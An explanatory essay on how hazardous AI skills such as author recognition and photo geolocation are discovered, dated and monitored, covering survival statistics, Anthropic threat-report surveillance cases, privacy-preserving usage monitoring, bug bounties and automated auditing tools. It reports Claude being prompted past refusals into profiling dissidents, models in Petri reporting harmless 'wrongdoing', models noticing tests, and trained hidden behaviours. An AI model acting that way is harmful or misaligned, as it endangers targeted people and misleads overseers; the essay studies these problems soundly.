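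Forum users also disagreed about when the skill first appeared. One had tried the experiment without success around the time of Opus 4.1. Another had got a similar result from the much older Sonnet 3.6, but only with many hints. A third claimed that Claude models had recognised them since Opus 4.5. Nobody has checked these reports, but they could all be true, because the result depends on how much the writer has published, how long the passage is and how the user asks. "Recognising authors" is too vague a skill to date, but a tester could date a more specific one, such as naming the author of 500 unpublished words at least half the time, for writers with a given amount of published work.

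The next version made the skill even harder to date. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026, 41 days after Piper's post. On the forum, one person whom Opus 4.7 had named said the new model refused far more often and never guessed correctly when it did answer. Another needed four turns to persuade it to guess, and even then their name wasn't among its first 20 guesses. Yet Opus 4.8 had identified the same person from 500 words of a different text.

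Opus 4.8 may have lost some of the skill, or its training may have made it reluctant to use a skill it still has. It's unclear whether Anthropic intended either change, so 28 May is only a possible date for the first safeguard. If the model is only reluctant, a more persuasive prompt might get it to use the skill again. Anthropic could investigate by testing versions of the model from before and after the relevant training, but ordinary users can't.

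### Why the average lag is too short

The average lag in a table of discovered skills is too low because the table omits skills that nobody has discovered yet, whose lags are already long or will be. Statisticians have a similar problem when they study how long patients live after an operation and some are still alive when the study ends. They call those cases censored, meaning that the researcher knows only a minimum survival time.

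Suppose eight models each have one hazardous skill from the day of release. People demonstrate four of the skills after 1, 1, 4 and 10 months. Nobody has noticed the other four, whose models have been out for 2, 6, 12 and 20 months. The four known lags have a mean of 4 months and a median of 2.5 months.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle censored data, uses all eight. Each time somebody demonstrates a skill, the method calculates what share of the skills still under observation remained unnoticed.

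| Month | Unnoticed skills under observation | Demonstrated that month | Estimated share still unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 = 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

Only five skills remain in month 4 because people have already demonstrated two, and one of the other models has been out for only 2 months. The estimated share of skills still unnoticed first drops below half in month 10, so the median lag is 10 months rather than 2.5.

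A simpler estimate of the average assumes that an unnoticed skill has the same chance of discovery every month:

average lag ≈ total months of observation ÷ number of demonstrations

The eight skills went unnoticed for a combined 56 months, and people demonstrated four of them. Dividing 56 by four gives an estimated average of 14 months to discovery. Even this is probably too short, because people first find the skills that are easiest to notice.

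In practice, nobody can do this calculation for hazardous skills, because it requires a list of the undiscovered ones. Hospital records show which patients are still alive, but developers have no such record of the skills they have missed. Statisticians call this problem truncation, and it is harder to correct than censoring because the missing cases don't appear in the data at all.

Truncation also makes discovery appear to be speeding up. The lags in the table fall from seven months in 2023 to a day or so in 2025 and 2026, but people have had less time to discover skills in recent models than in GPT-4. If a skill takes two years to discover in a model released in April 2026, it can't be in the table yet.

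Frequent releases have a similar effect. If everyone moves to the newest model and a new one arrives every six weeks, nobody will record a lag of more than six weeks. Someone who notices a skill in the newest model will measure the lag from that model's release, even if the skill first appeared three versions earlier.

### Dating a skill after the fact

Testers can correct some of these errors by running a new test on old models. Suppose a company releases models in months 0, 12, 24 and 36, and in month 37 a user shows that the newest can match anonymous reviews to their authors. The apparent lag is one month. Researchers then test all four models, and all but the oldest pass. The skill has been available since month 12, so the real lag is 25 months.

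Researchers need to test every version, because a later model can be worse than an earlier one. GPT-5, for instance, was worse than o3 at identifying where photos were taken. If researchers worked backwards from the newest model and stopped at the first failure, they could miss an older model that passed.

One advantage of testing old models is that a photograph taken this year can't have been in the training data of a model from 2023. But researchers in 2026 know better ways to prompt than users did in 2023, so a pass with modern prompting shows that the old model had the skill, but not that anyone at the time could have used it. Repeating the test with a simple question like those users asked in 2023 would help show whether they could have.

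Anthropic gave several models the same photographs and tweets in its September 2026 tests, so it could run those tests on its older models too and estimate when each level of accuracy first appeared. This method would date only skills that somebody has thought to test.

### What makes the lag shorter or longer

Some skills are much easier to demonstrate than others. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) only had to take a photo without obvious landmarks and type "Guess where this photo was taken". He knew the answer, so he could judge the reply immediately. Showing that a model can infer personal attributes from people's posts takes more work, because someone has to collect the posts and establish the facts about each writer. Showing that a scam letter works is harder still, because someone has to try to deceive people with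 it.

If users can demonstrate a skill in a day, the developer could usually have tested for it just as quickly. Very short lags between release and discovery are therefore more embarrassing for developers than long ones, at least when the test needs only a few photographs and a short question.

When a new skill gets attention on social media, more people try it, but more bad evidence appears too. Willison had to turn off ChatGPT's memory to stop it from using his earlier conversations as clues. Anyone who left it on could have posted an impressive demonstration of a skill the model didn't have. Attention can therefore lead to real discoveries sooner, but it can also make the public date of a discovery too early.

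Better prompting keeps revealing more skill after the first demonstration. In November 2025, seven months after o3's release, *GEO-Detective* (2025) described software that gives a model extra tools and a set procedure for working out where photographs were taken. The software did about 3% to 5% better than o3 on average. Anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated what a determined user could do by the end of the year.

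Researchers sometimes delay publication to give developers a chance to prepare a safeguard. Staab and colleagues, for example, gave their data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing. This slightly lengthens the time between a model's release and public knowledge of the skill, so a shorter lag isn't always better.

When a developer withdraws an old model, outsiders can no longer test it. If Anthropic withdrew every version before Opus 4.7, nobody outside the company could check the forum user's claim about Opus 4.5. Even a model that remains available may behave differently over time, because developers can change the instructions that accompany it. Stevens suspected that such a change had affected his results from one day to the next.

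### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, or shut the model down. For example, Anthropic added filters that block requests related to weapons development after it caught people misusing Claude for that purpose. If users discover a skill three months after release and the developer blocks it two months later, people can misuse it for about five months.

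With open weights, anyone can download the model's files, so the developer has no such control. If Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, stopped offering the model, people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. The time between discovery and the first safeguard then matters much less, and any protection has to come from somewhere else, such as changes to the photographs themselves. *Not Where You Think* (2026) uses the models' own reasoning to find and reduce the location clues in a picture.

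Discovering a hazardous skill before release matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withhold the model afterward. Anthropic published its test results for Kimi K3 after people could already download it. Anthropic could still warn the public about the model's ability to locate people, but it was too late to withhold the model.

Open models make it easier to work out when a skill first appeared, because researchers can keep the exact files and run new tests on them years later, without worrying that a company has changed the instructions or withdrawn the model. Some developers also publish the version from before the final stages of training. One forum user suggested comparing the two versions to see whether that training had hidden a model's ability to recognise authors.

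## What does watching real use reveal that testing before release does not?

A police analyst who uses a model to pick out dissidents has no reason to post about it, but if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may have a record of the analyst's prompts. Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates misuse of Claude, and the surveillance cases in its September 2026 report show what the operators wanted, which skills they combined to get it, and which staff they no longer needed.

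### Four surveillance operations

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, or someone acting for it. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for the posters' locations, demographic groups and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each answer. This is attribute inference, the skill that Staab and colleagues measured on Reddit in 2023. Journalists had earlier described S2T products that could go on to infiltrate private chat groups and hack devices, but Anthropic found no evidence that this operation had done either.

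Another operator tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator worked in Chinese, spoke no Arabic, and had already copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into profiles that noted money troubles, separation from family and disillusionment. The operator also picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, where the authorities could pressure those relatives. Over several days, Claude drafted approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas in bulk.

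In China, a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but after more prompting it wrote guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive interviews and close monitoring. In a related case, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on critics abroad and asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked unevenly in these cases, and that in one of them Claude complied over many sessions.

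The largest system, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks for the state intelligence service. One subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, used Claude to engineer it. Lakana 360 can identify people by voice when they change SIM cards, and it writes a dossier on any phone number. At the subscriber's request, it doesn't require a warrant to write these dossiers. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped the design work but didn't affect the deployed system, because it runs on local computers with local models.

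Testers could have measured most of these abilities separately, but would have had little reason to worry about translation, form-filling or ordinary programming. The operators supplied the stolen messages, the access to phone networks and the power to arrest people. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In another Chinese case, a religious affairs unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Weapons threat models usually focus on the rare expertise an AI model supplies, but these operations also needed a lot of common expertise, which used to require a large staff.

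The operators in the surveillance cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Testing only whether the newest model crosses a threshold could therefore miss skills that less capable models already have at a useful level. Stricter safeguards or limited access may have kept these operators from using Fable and Mythos, so the cases don't show that those two models would be less useful for surveillance.

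Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to any of these four operations, but it says a little more about some propaganda cases. It found one in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform. Iranian propaganda staff registered through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but then revealed their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. OpenAI had similar luck with a Chinese official, whose use of ChatGPT helped it uncover a campaign against critics abroad, according to NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help*.

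### From misuse to new tests

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published the threat report and its tests of how well models locate people and write drone software. What Anthropic says about the tests is much better evidence for weapons than for surveillance that investigators first found the misuse, colleagues then built tests for it, and engineers then added safeguards.

| | Surveillance | Conventional weapons |
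|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic disrupted the misuse | January to July 2026 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| Whether the misuse prompted the tests | Not stated | Yes, for the drone tests |
| Whether new blocking software followed | Unclear | Yes |

Anthropic says it focused on drones because its investigators had found people misusing models to work on them. It also introduced the classifiers that block weapons requests after finding misuse. It calls the surveillance tests "complementary" to the threat report but doesn't say which came first. In its summary, Anthropic seems to say that the new classifiers cover both weapons and surveillance, but in its conclusion it mentions only weapons.

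Anthropic also doesn't say when it began building the tests. The results include Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, so at least some of the testing probably took place in mid-2026. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4V's location skills in 2023, so watching users may have moved surveillance up Anthropic's list of priorities without revealing a previously unknown skill.

Tests make it possible to compare models, which case studies can't do because each operator picks a different task. In one drone test, a model writes software that steers a simulated drone through the last few hundred metres to a vehicle, using a camera and no GPS. When the vehicle moved at road speed, Opus 5's software hit it in 47% of launches, Mythos Preview's in 20% and Sonnet 5's in none. No model's software could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle, so those settings can still show improvement in later models.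 Anthropic says it relies on its investigators to show that the threat is real and on the simulations to show how quickly models are improving.

The new surveillance tests cover only part of what the investigators saw. They measure skills like those the profiling platform relied on, but not whether a model can recruit an informant in a foreign dialect or build a phone-tapping system.

### What the Citizen Lab researchers want

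The fullest outside response came from the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) argue that AI companies should act against governments that use their models to silence critics abroad. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the civil society news site anoni.net, they want developers to treat this as a separate threat category from domestic surveillance and influence operations. That would add one kind of surveillance to a company's list of threats, but it wouldn't commit the company to a capability threshold.

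Pundyk and colleagues also ask companies to publish what they find, warn the people affected and preserve evidence. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks. Warning people is harder for an AI developer, because a Uyghur whose messages an operator pastes into Claude may never have had a Claude account. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members understand. By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI.

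For detection, the researchers advise companies to flag accounts that combine social media monitoring, location-finding, guesses about political leanings and profiles of people's weaknesses, rather than rely on obvious words of repression. In an invented example, 100 of 10 million accounts belong to spies. A filter for location requests catches 90 of the spies but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other accounts, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are real cases. A filter that requires the whole combination catches only 60 spies but wrongly flags one in 100,000 other accounts, or about 100, which leaves staff with about 160 accounts, few enough to check properly.

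The second filter would still flag some legitimate users. A human rights investigator identifying members of a militia also monitors posts, finds locations and infers political loyalties. Profiling people's weaknesses is probably the best sign of misuse, since an investigator seldom needs to know who is short of money.

### Surveying conversations without reading them

A filter looks for something its designers have already described. To find uses that nobody expected, a developer needs an overview of what people are doing, and reading millions of private conversations would be both impractical and intrusive. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described an alternative in *Clio* (2024), in which models do the reading:

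1. A model summarises each conversation, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are close together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, and the system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
4. Another check removes private details that are still in the descriptions, and staff browse the groups that remain.

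If 40,000 people sent a new model holiday pictures and asked where they were taken, staff would see a group of requests with a title such as "identify the location of a personal photograph" and its rough size, but no pictures or names. They would see this even if nobody had predicted the skill or written a test for it. They would still not know how often the answers were right, so they would next test the model on photographs with known locations.

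Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. But the protection for small groups also hides rare misuse. The consultant in Mali was one subscriber, and Clio would have placed his project in a large group about software or telecommunications, where it would not have been visible.

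Later work makes the conflict between privacy and detection exact. In *Urania* (2025), researchers at Google built a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a published result. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections that differ by one conversation, and let *M* be the system that produces the report. For every set of possible reports *S*:

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*) + δ

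The number ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, adding one conversation can make any given report at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A reader of the report therefore can't tell with any confidence whether a particular conversation was in the collection. This also protects a man who asks once where his former partner lives. A developer that wants to catch him needs a separate system that examines individual conversations, which reduces privacy.

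Both kinds of system can miss harmful requests that look innocent. Two Iranian surveillance units, which together profiled thousands of people, asked Claude for ordinary-sounding software as well as openly hostile work. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance tools. An accurate summary such as "fix a bug in a browser add-on" would not have revealed that the add-on posed as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users.

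A developer also can't see what happens on other companies' models or on private computers, such as those that run Lakana 360. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could see the question, but not what the users did with DeepSeek afterwards.

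### Reports from outsiders

Independent researchers and ordinary users can report some of what developers miss, if there is somewhere to send it. Software companies have long accepted reports of security flaws. Many promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, and some pay a bounty. This arrangement is a poor fit for surprising skills, which may not involve a security flaw. Nobody had broken into a system or tricked the model past a refusal when Claude Opus 4.7 identified Kelsey Piper as the author of 125 unpublished words.

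*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system for reporting flaws. Researchers would fill in a standard report, and developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect people who test in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to other companies whose models might have the same problem. Sharing reports this way suits privacy skills well, because Anthropic found that models from several developers were about equally accurate at estimating where a person lives from tweets.

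Legal protection matters because a careful test may break a company's terms of use. A researcher who asks a model to profile 500 volunteers looks much like a stalker or a spy, and could lose their account halfway through. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the law that forbids bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Researchers therefore depend on developers' promises for much of their protection.

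AI developers' safety bounties have mostly rewarded people for finding ways around safeguards in listed domains. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's refusals on many subjects at once. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past its biology safeguards. Piper's discovery would not have qualified for either bounty.

A bounty for skills would need its own standard of proof. To screen out lucky guesses, the developer could pay only if the result held up on new cases with known answers, such as 100 photographs the finder had never seen. The bounty's rules would also need to ban tests on people who had not agreed to take part, or they would reward researchers for finding strangers' homes.

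Bounty programmes attract criminals too. One member of the extortion gang in Anthropic's threat report claimed rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the gang had robbed. The same person appeared to collect other people's bounty submissions to learn about targets. A public archive of reports on how to find private individuals would be just as useful to a stalker, so a developer should name the skill and publish the score but withhold the method.

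### What it costs to learn this way

Monitoring starts after release, so some people may be harmed before a developer learns anything. Anthropic caught the Persian Gulf platform before it became operational, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), but the Iranian browser add-on was already collecting identities. Pundyk and colleagues note that the threat report doesn't show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack. Harm can begin well before an attack. In their earlier interviews, people whom governments had targeted abroad described fear and isolation, and some had withdrawn from campaigning.

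Monitoring also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. A dissident may ask a model to translate a witness statement or plan a protest, and a company that keeps and examines conversations then holds a record her government would like to see. Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 5* warns that governments and companies can view conversations with their AI systems. One protection it discusses is a proxy, a service between the user and the model. If a proxy mixes many people's requests together, the developer can't easily link one person's requests to each other. That protects the dissident, but it would also defeat the filter for combinations of skills, because a spy's requests would be just as hard to link.

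Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, so they are weak evidence of typical misuse and can't show how common surveillance is. A company that publishes the operations it finds may look worse than one that finds the same operations and doesn't publish them. Pundyk and colleagues suspect that OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI see similar activity, but without standard reporting, outsiders can't compare the companies.

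A standard report could protect investigations and still give the number of accounts closed for each kind of misuse, how the company found them, and how long each operation ran before the ban. The last figure would be especially useful because it would show how much time a new safeguard or an earlier test might have saved.

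## Can hazardous skills be found without a list?

Monitoring reveals a skill only after somebody has used it, and a test written in advance covers only the skills its writers thought of. Open-ended capability discovery instead generates new tasks to find out what a model can do, without a fixed list of skills. Software can already find thousands of skills this way for a few hundred dollars, but picking out the hazardous ones is much harder.

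### One model sets the tasks and another attempts them

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a system in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can fill both roles. Each round has six steps, shown here with an invented example:

1. The software shows the scientist a task that the subject has already passed, along with summaries of other earlier tasks. The first tasks are trivial, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!"
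2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes it as a short program containing two tasks, their instructions and a scoring method. It might ask which country a greeting comes from, using "How's she cuttin'?" (Ireland) and "Ey up, me duck" (England).
3. The software runs the program on the subject and returns any errors, along with the subject's results. The scientist has up to five rounds to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
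4. A filter finds the five most similar tasks in the archive and asks GPT-4o whether the new one is "interestingly new". The software discards it if the answer is no.
5. The subject attempts the tasks five times, and a 60% success rate counts as a pass. The program itself scores answers with one correct solution, while GPT-4o judges stories, arguments and other free-form answers.
6. The software stores the tasks and results in the archive, then shows the scientist a new sample before its next proposal.

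Nobody would worry about the greeting task, but a few rounds later, a similar task might be to infer a writer's home town. The search could therefore lead to attribute inference even if nobody had considered stalking.

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models. The table's last column is calculated from the success rates they published for each task group.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks | Groups of similar tasks | Tasks passed, according to the scoring |
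|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 90% |

The first run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each task that passed the filter. About one proposal in five was still passing near the end, so GPT-4o could probably have continued for much longer.

The task groups ranged from legal drafting to recipes and humour. GPT-4o passed every legal task but only 55% of the advanced mathematics tasks. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, passed 28% of its puzzles.

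None of the 98 group titles mentions personal data, finding people or fraud. A few such tasks could still be in broader groups, because the software didn't create groups of fewer than 16 tasks. The system could not have revealed that a model can work out where a photograph was taken or research people online, because the tasks used only text and the instructions prohibited internet access.

### Some of the surprises don't hold up

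Lu and colleagues highlight GPT-4o's failures on very easy tasks. For example, when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. In another task, it reversed the words of a sentence and capitalised them correctly but forgot to change "dog" to "cat".

The successes are less convincing. The most impressive is solving a logic riddle about five houses, which Lu and colleagues describe as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. The version they print has 15 clues and is nearly identical to the zebra puzzle, a famous brain-teaser from 1962, so GPT-4o may have memorized the answer.

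In another success, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from drawings. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a 3-unit triangle on top, 7 units in all, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no object fits both. GPT-4o passed by describing a plain pyramid.

Three of the printed answers don't match their questions. A question about Lojban, an invented language, has an answer about a different invented language, and a question about aliens called Resonants has an answer about Chromavores. Lu and colleagues list both as successes. They list the third as a failure because GPT-4o had to make a cipher from colour words and used animals instead. Each family contains two tasks, so the paper most likely pairs one task's question with the other's answer. If so, GPT-4o may not have failed the cipher task. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the thousands they didn't pick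 are unlikely to be more reliable.

In a survey of people who had used chatbots, participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic judge's scores, with an F1 of 0.86, although the judge was slightly too generous. Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, because people accepted far fewer of GPT-4o's answers as tasks got harder, while the judge passed about as many as before. The judge is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, which a search for unexpected skills depends on heavily. It also rejected some correct answers, including a solution to a quadratic equation.

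The survey participants couldn't narrow down the results much either. They called about 37% of the outcomes surprising, which would be roughly 490 of GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks. Lu and colleagues also asked a model to predict what people would find surprising, but the model flagged trivial successes and missed interesting failures. In the end, they chose the surprising examples themselves.

### Searching for behaviours and searching for skills

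Many of the automated testing tools released since 2025 look for behaviours (what a model tends to do) rather than capabilities (what it can do). For example, a model can have the capability to work out a stranger's address without ever showing the behaviour of volunteering it.

Investigator agents are models that look for ways to produce a chosen behaviour in another model. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained such agents to write a single prompt that draws out a response with a property described in advance, and reported success rates above 80%. Researchers don't need to know which prompt will work, but they must specify the behaviour they want to see, so the method can't reveal a skill that nobody has described.

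Models can also write whole tests for a named behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this. A researcher names a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and models write scenarios, play the users and score the conversations. The team checked the tool on ten models it had instructed to behave oddly, and the tool distinguished nine of them from the normal versions. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, but the normal model did that just as often.

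Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool for broader exploration. A person writes a short scenario, an "auditor" model acts it out with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the conversation for 36 kinds of behaviour. The auditor can go back and try another approach if the first fails. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Some of the models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models from noticing they are being tested. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

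Petri could show whether a model agrees to look for a woman hiding from her former partner, but not whether it would find her, because the auditor makes up the search results. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its audits of models in simulated high-stakes situations, which examine what models might try to do rather than whether they would succeed.

Adaptive task generation does look for capabilities. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had a model divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 tasks to test them. Testing everything is expensive, so their system, ACE, uses early results to decide what to test next. It places the capabilities on a map, with similar ones close together, and predicts the score *f*(*z*) at each point *z*. One version then tests the capability whose prediction is least certain:

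next capability = the untested *z* with the largest Var[*f*(*z*)]

If a model does well on linear equations and factoring, ACE can predict its score on quadratic equations fairly confidently, so it might test probability instead. This saves money if related capabilities have similar scores, as Afkanpour and colleagues assume. But ACE could easily miss a hazardous skill that is much stronger than related skills. A team also has to choose the domain first, and if it chooses mathematics, it won't find out whether a model can recognise authors.

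*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on Automated Capability Discovery, but its purpose is to create skills. Its system repeatedly merges small models into new ones and generates tasks to test them. The tasks get harder when most models pass and easier when most fail. On average, groups of eight small models covered about 3% more benchmark questions than GPT-4o, where a question counts as covered if any of the eight gets it right. Groups of three did worse than GPT-4o.

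The system drops tasks that no model can solve, which makes sense in training because such tasks are often faulty or impossible. A search for hazards should keep the unsolved tasks that are valid and try them on every new model, since the first success would be an early warning.

| Method | What people supply | What the software looks for | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery | Trivial starter tasks | Any new kind of task | Capabilities |
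| ACE | A domain | The capability whose score is hardest to predict | Capabilities |
| Investigator agents | A description of a behaviour | A prompt that produces it | Behaviours |
| Bloom | A description of a behaviour | How often it occurs in varied scenarios | Behaviours |
| Petri | Short scenarios | Worrying conduct of many kinds | Behaviours |

### A worked search for personal harms

A developer could adapt Automated Capability Discovery to look for skills that help one person harm another. For example, the scientist model might propose this task: "From a customer's restaurant reviews, work out which evenings their home is usually empty." No safety framework lists this skill, but it would help a burglar. The search would have four stages.

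**Generating tasks.** The team gives the scientist everyday material, such as reviews, receipts and photographs, and asks for new tasks without mentioning harm. The scientist doesn't have to consider how a burglar would use the material, so it has less reason to refuse. Refusals are a practical problem for this kind of work, and Gupta and colleagues designed Bloom to remind its models of a test's purpose partly to prevent them. This stage fails if the scientist never proposes a task that uses the reviews this way.

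A second model rates each skill for misuse, based on whether somebody could use it against a person who hasn't agreed to it, what they would gain, and how hard it would be without AI. This step still requires some form of list, because the rater needs an idea of what counts as harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, starts from the position that defining one depends on having a threat model. General questions can cover more unexpected skills than a list of domains can, but the rater will miss a task involving empty homes if it doesn't connect them with burglary.

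**Testing on synthetic people.** Ordinary software picks each invented person's weekly routine at random, and a model then writes reviews to fit it. If a model made up the routines too, the model being tested might guess them correctly just because both models assume that people eat out on Fridays.

As a control, the team also swaps the reviews between people. If the subject identifies the empty evenings 60% of the time with the right reviews and 58% with somebody else's, the reviews have given it almost no information. The clues may also be too obvious, as they can be in other synthetic text.

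Human experts such as burglary detectives, domestic abuse workers and bank fraud staff can examine the skills an AI has demonstrated and say whether offenders would bother with them or already have an easier method. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a precedent for human review, in which researchers checked every machine-written scenario before using it. Experts may still dismiss a skill because they have never seen a criminal use it, which is likely to be the case for any new skill.

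A hypothetical example shows where such a search is most likely to fail. Suppose it produces 1,330 tasks, ten of which involve hazardous skills. The rater catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,320, or 66 tasks. The subject then passes the tests for five of the eight hazardous skills and 50 of the 66 harmless ones, leaving the experts with 55 cases. Reviewing them at two hours each would take one person less than three weeks.

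Building tests for all 74 flagged tasks would take longer, but a large developer could do it. Making sure that the 1,330 proposed tasks include the ten hazardous ones would be much harder, because rating, testing and expert review cannot catch a task that the scientist never proposed.

### Blind spots in the search

The model that designs the tests and the model being tested have usually learned from much of the same text, so they may share assumptions about what a model can do. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it warned that models weren't particularly good at inventing detailed strategies from scratch, though they were good at producing variations on a person's idea. Newer models may be more inventive.

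Using several models as scientists helps. The filter accepted about 57% of the tasks from Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with 27% of those from GPT-4o. But nine of the 46 groups in the Claude run, with about 22% of its tasks, have "quantum" in their titles, including quantum-inspired music and storytelling. Despite their different subjects, many of these tasks probably test much the same ability to write a plausible description of an imaginary system.

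A change of language can also make an old task look new. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes a system that generates mathematics problems. Small models in this system sometimes rewrote English problems in Spanish, which produced valid problems but didn't change the mathematics. One way to check whether two tasks test different skills is to try both on many models. If the same models always pass both, the second task probably adds little.

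The model that conducts a search can also affect whether it finds a behaviour known to be present. In the Bloom experiments, one model was altered to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the altered model scored only about one point higher than the normal one on a ten-point scale, compared with about six points higher when other models conducted them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated audit results can also depend on the background information given to the auditor.

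*AuditBench* (2026) tests whether an investigator model can identify a hidden behaviour. Researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 such behaviours, then told a Claude model to find the behaviour in each. Anthropic found that the investigator often ignored accurate evidence from its tools or failed to turn it into the right explanation. An open-ended search is harder because nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find.

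Comparing models can partly make up for the lack of an answer key. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) applied Petri to normal models and to versions with their refusals removed. With the more reliable combinations of auditor and judge, Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two almost perfectly. Comparison works for behaviours but not for personal facts, because if two models name different home towns for the same stranger, the difference doesn't show whether either is right.

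### Has any system found a hazardous skill first?

None of the systems described here is reported to have found a hazardous skill before users did. Lu and colleagues suggest that their method might uncover a new way around a model's safeguards, but they give no example. Petri has found worrying behaviours, which are not the same as hazardous skills. Developers may have found such skills privately, but they can't expect outsiders to credit them for unpublished discoveries.

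Researchers could test the promise on a skill that users have already noticed. They would search a model from before that point, using a scientist model whose training data also ended before then, because one trained later might just reproduce news reports. If the search proposed the skill within a reasonable number of rounds, there would be good reason to expect it to work on new models.

An easier check is already possible, because Lu and colleagues published all 5,598 tasks from their three main runs. Anyone can look through them for attribute inference, which Staab and colleagues had measured in 2023. Finding such a task would show that the search can identify this skill, though only after researchers already had. Finding none would be a bad sign, because the skill needs only text and the system could easily have tested it.

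### The danger of publishing the results

A successful search for personal harms would produce a dangerous archive. The second stage ranks tasks by how useful they are to an offender, and the third shows which ones work, so anyone who stole the archive would have a guide to the most harmful methods.

Keeping the search software secret would achieve little because the code for Automated Capability Discovery and Petri is already public. A scammer with a few hundred dollars could run his own search without needing ethics approval or synthetic people. Researchers therefore have some reason to search first, but they should protect the results more carefully than the software.

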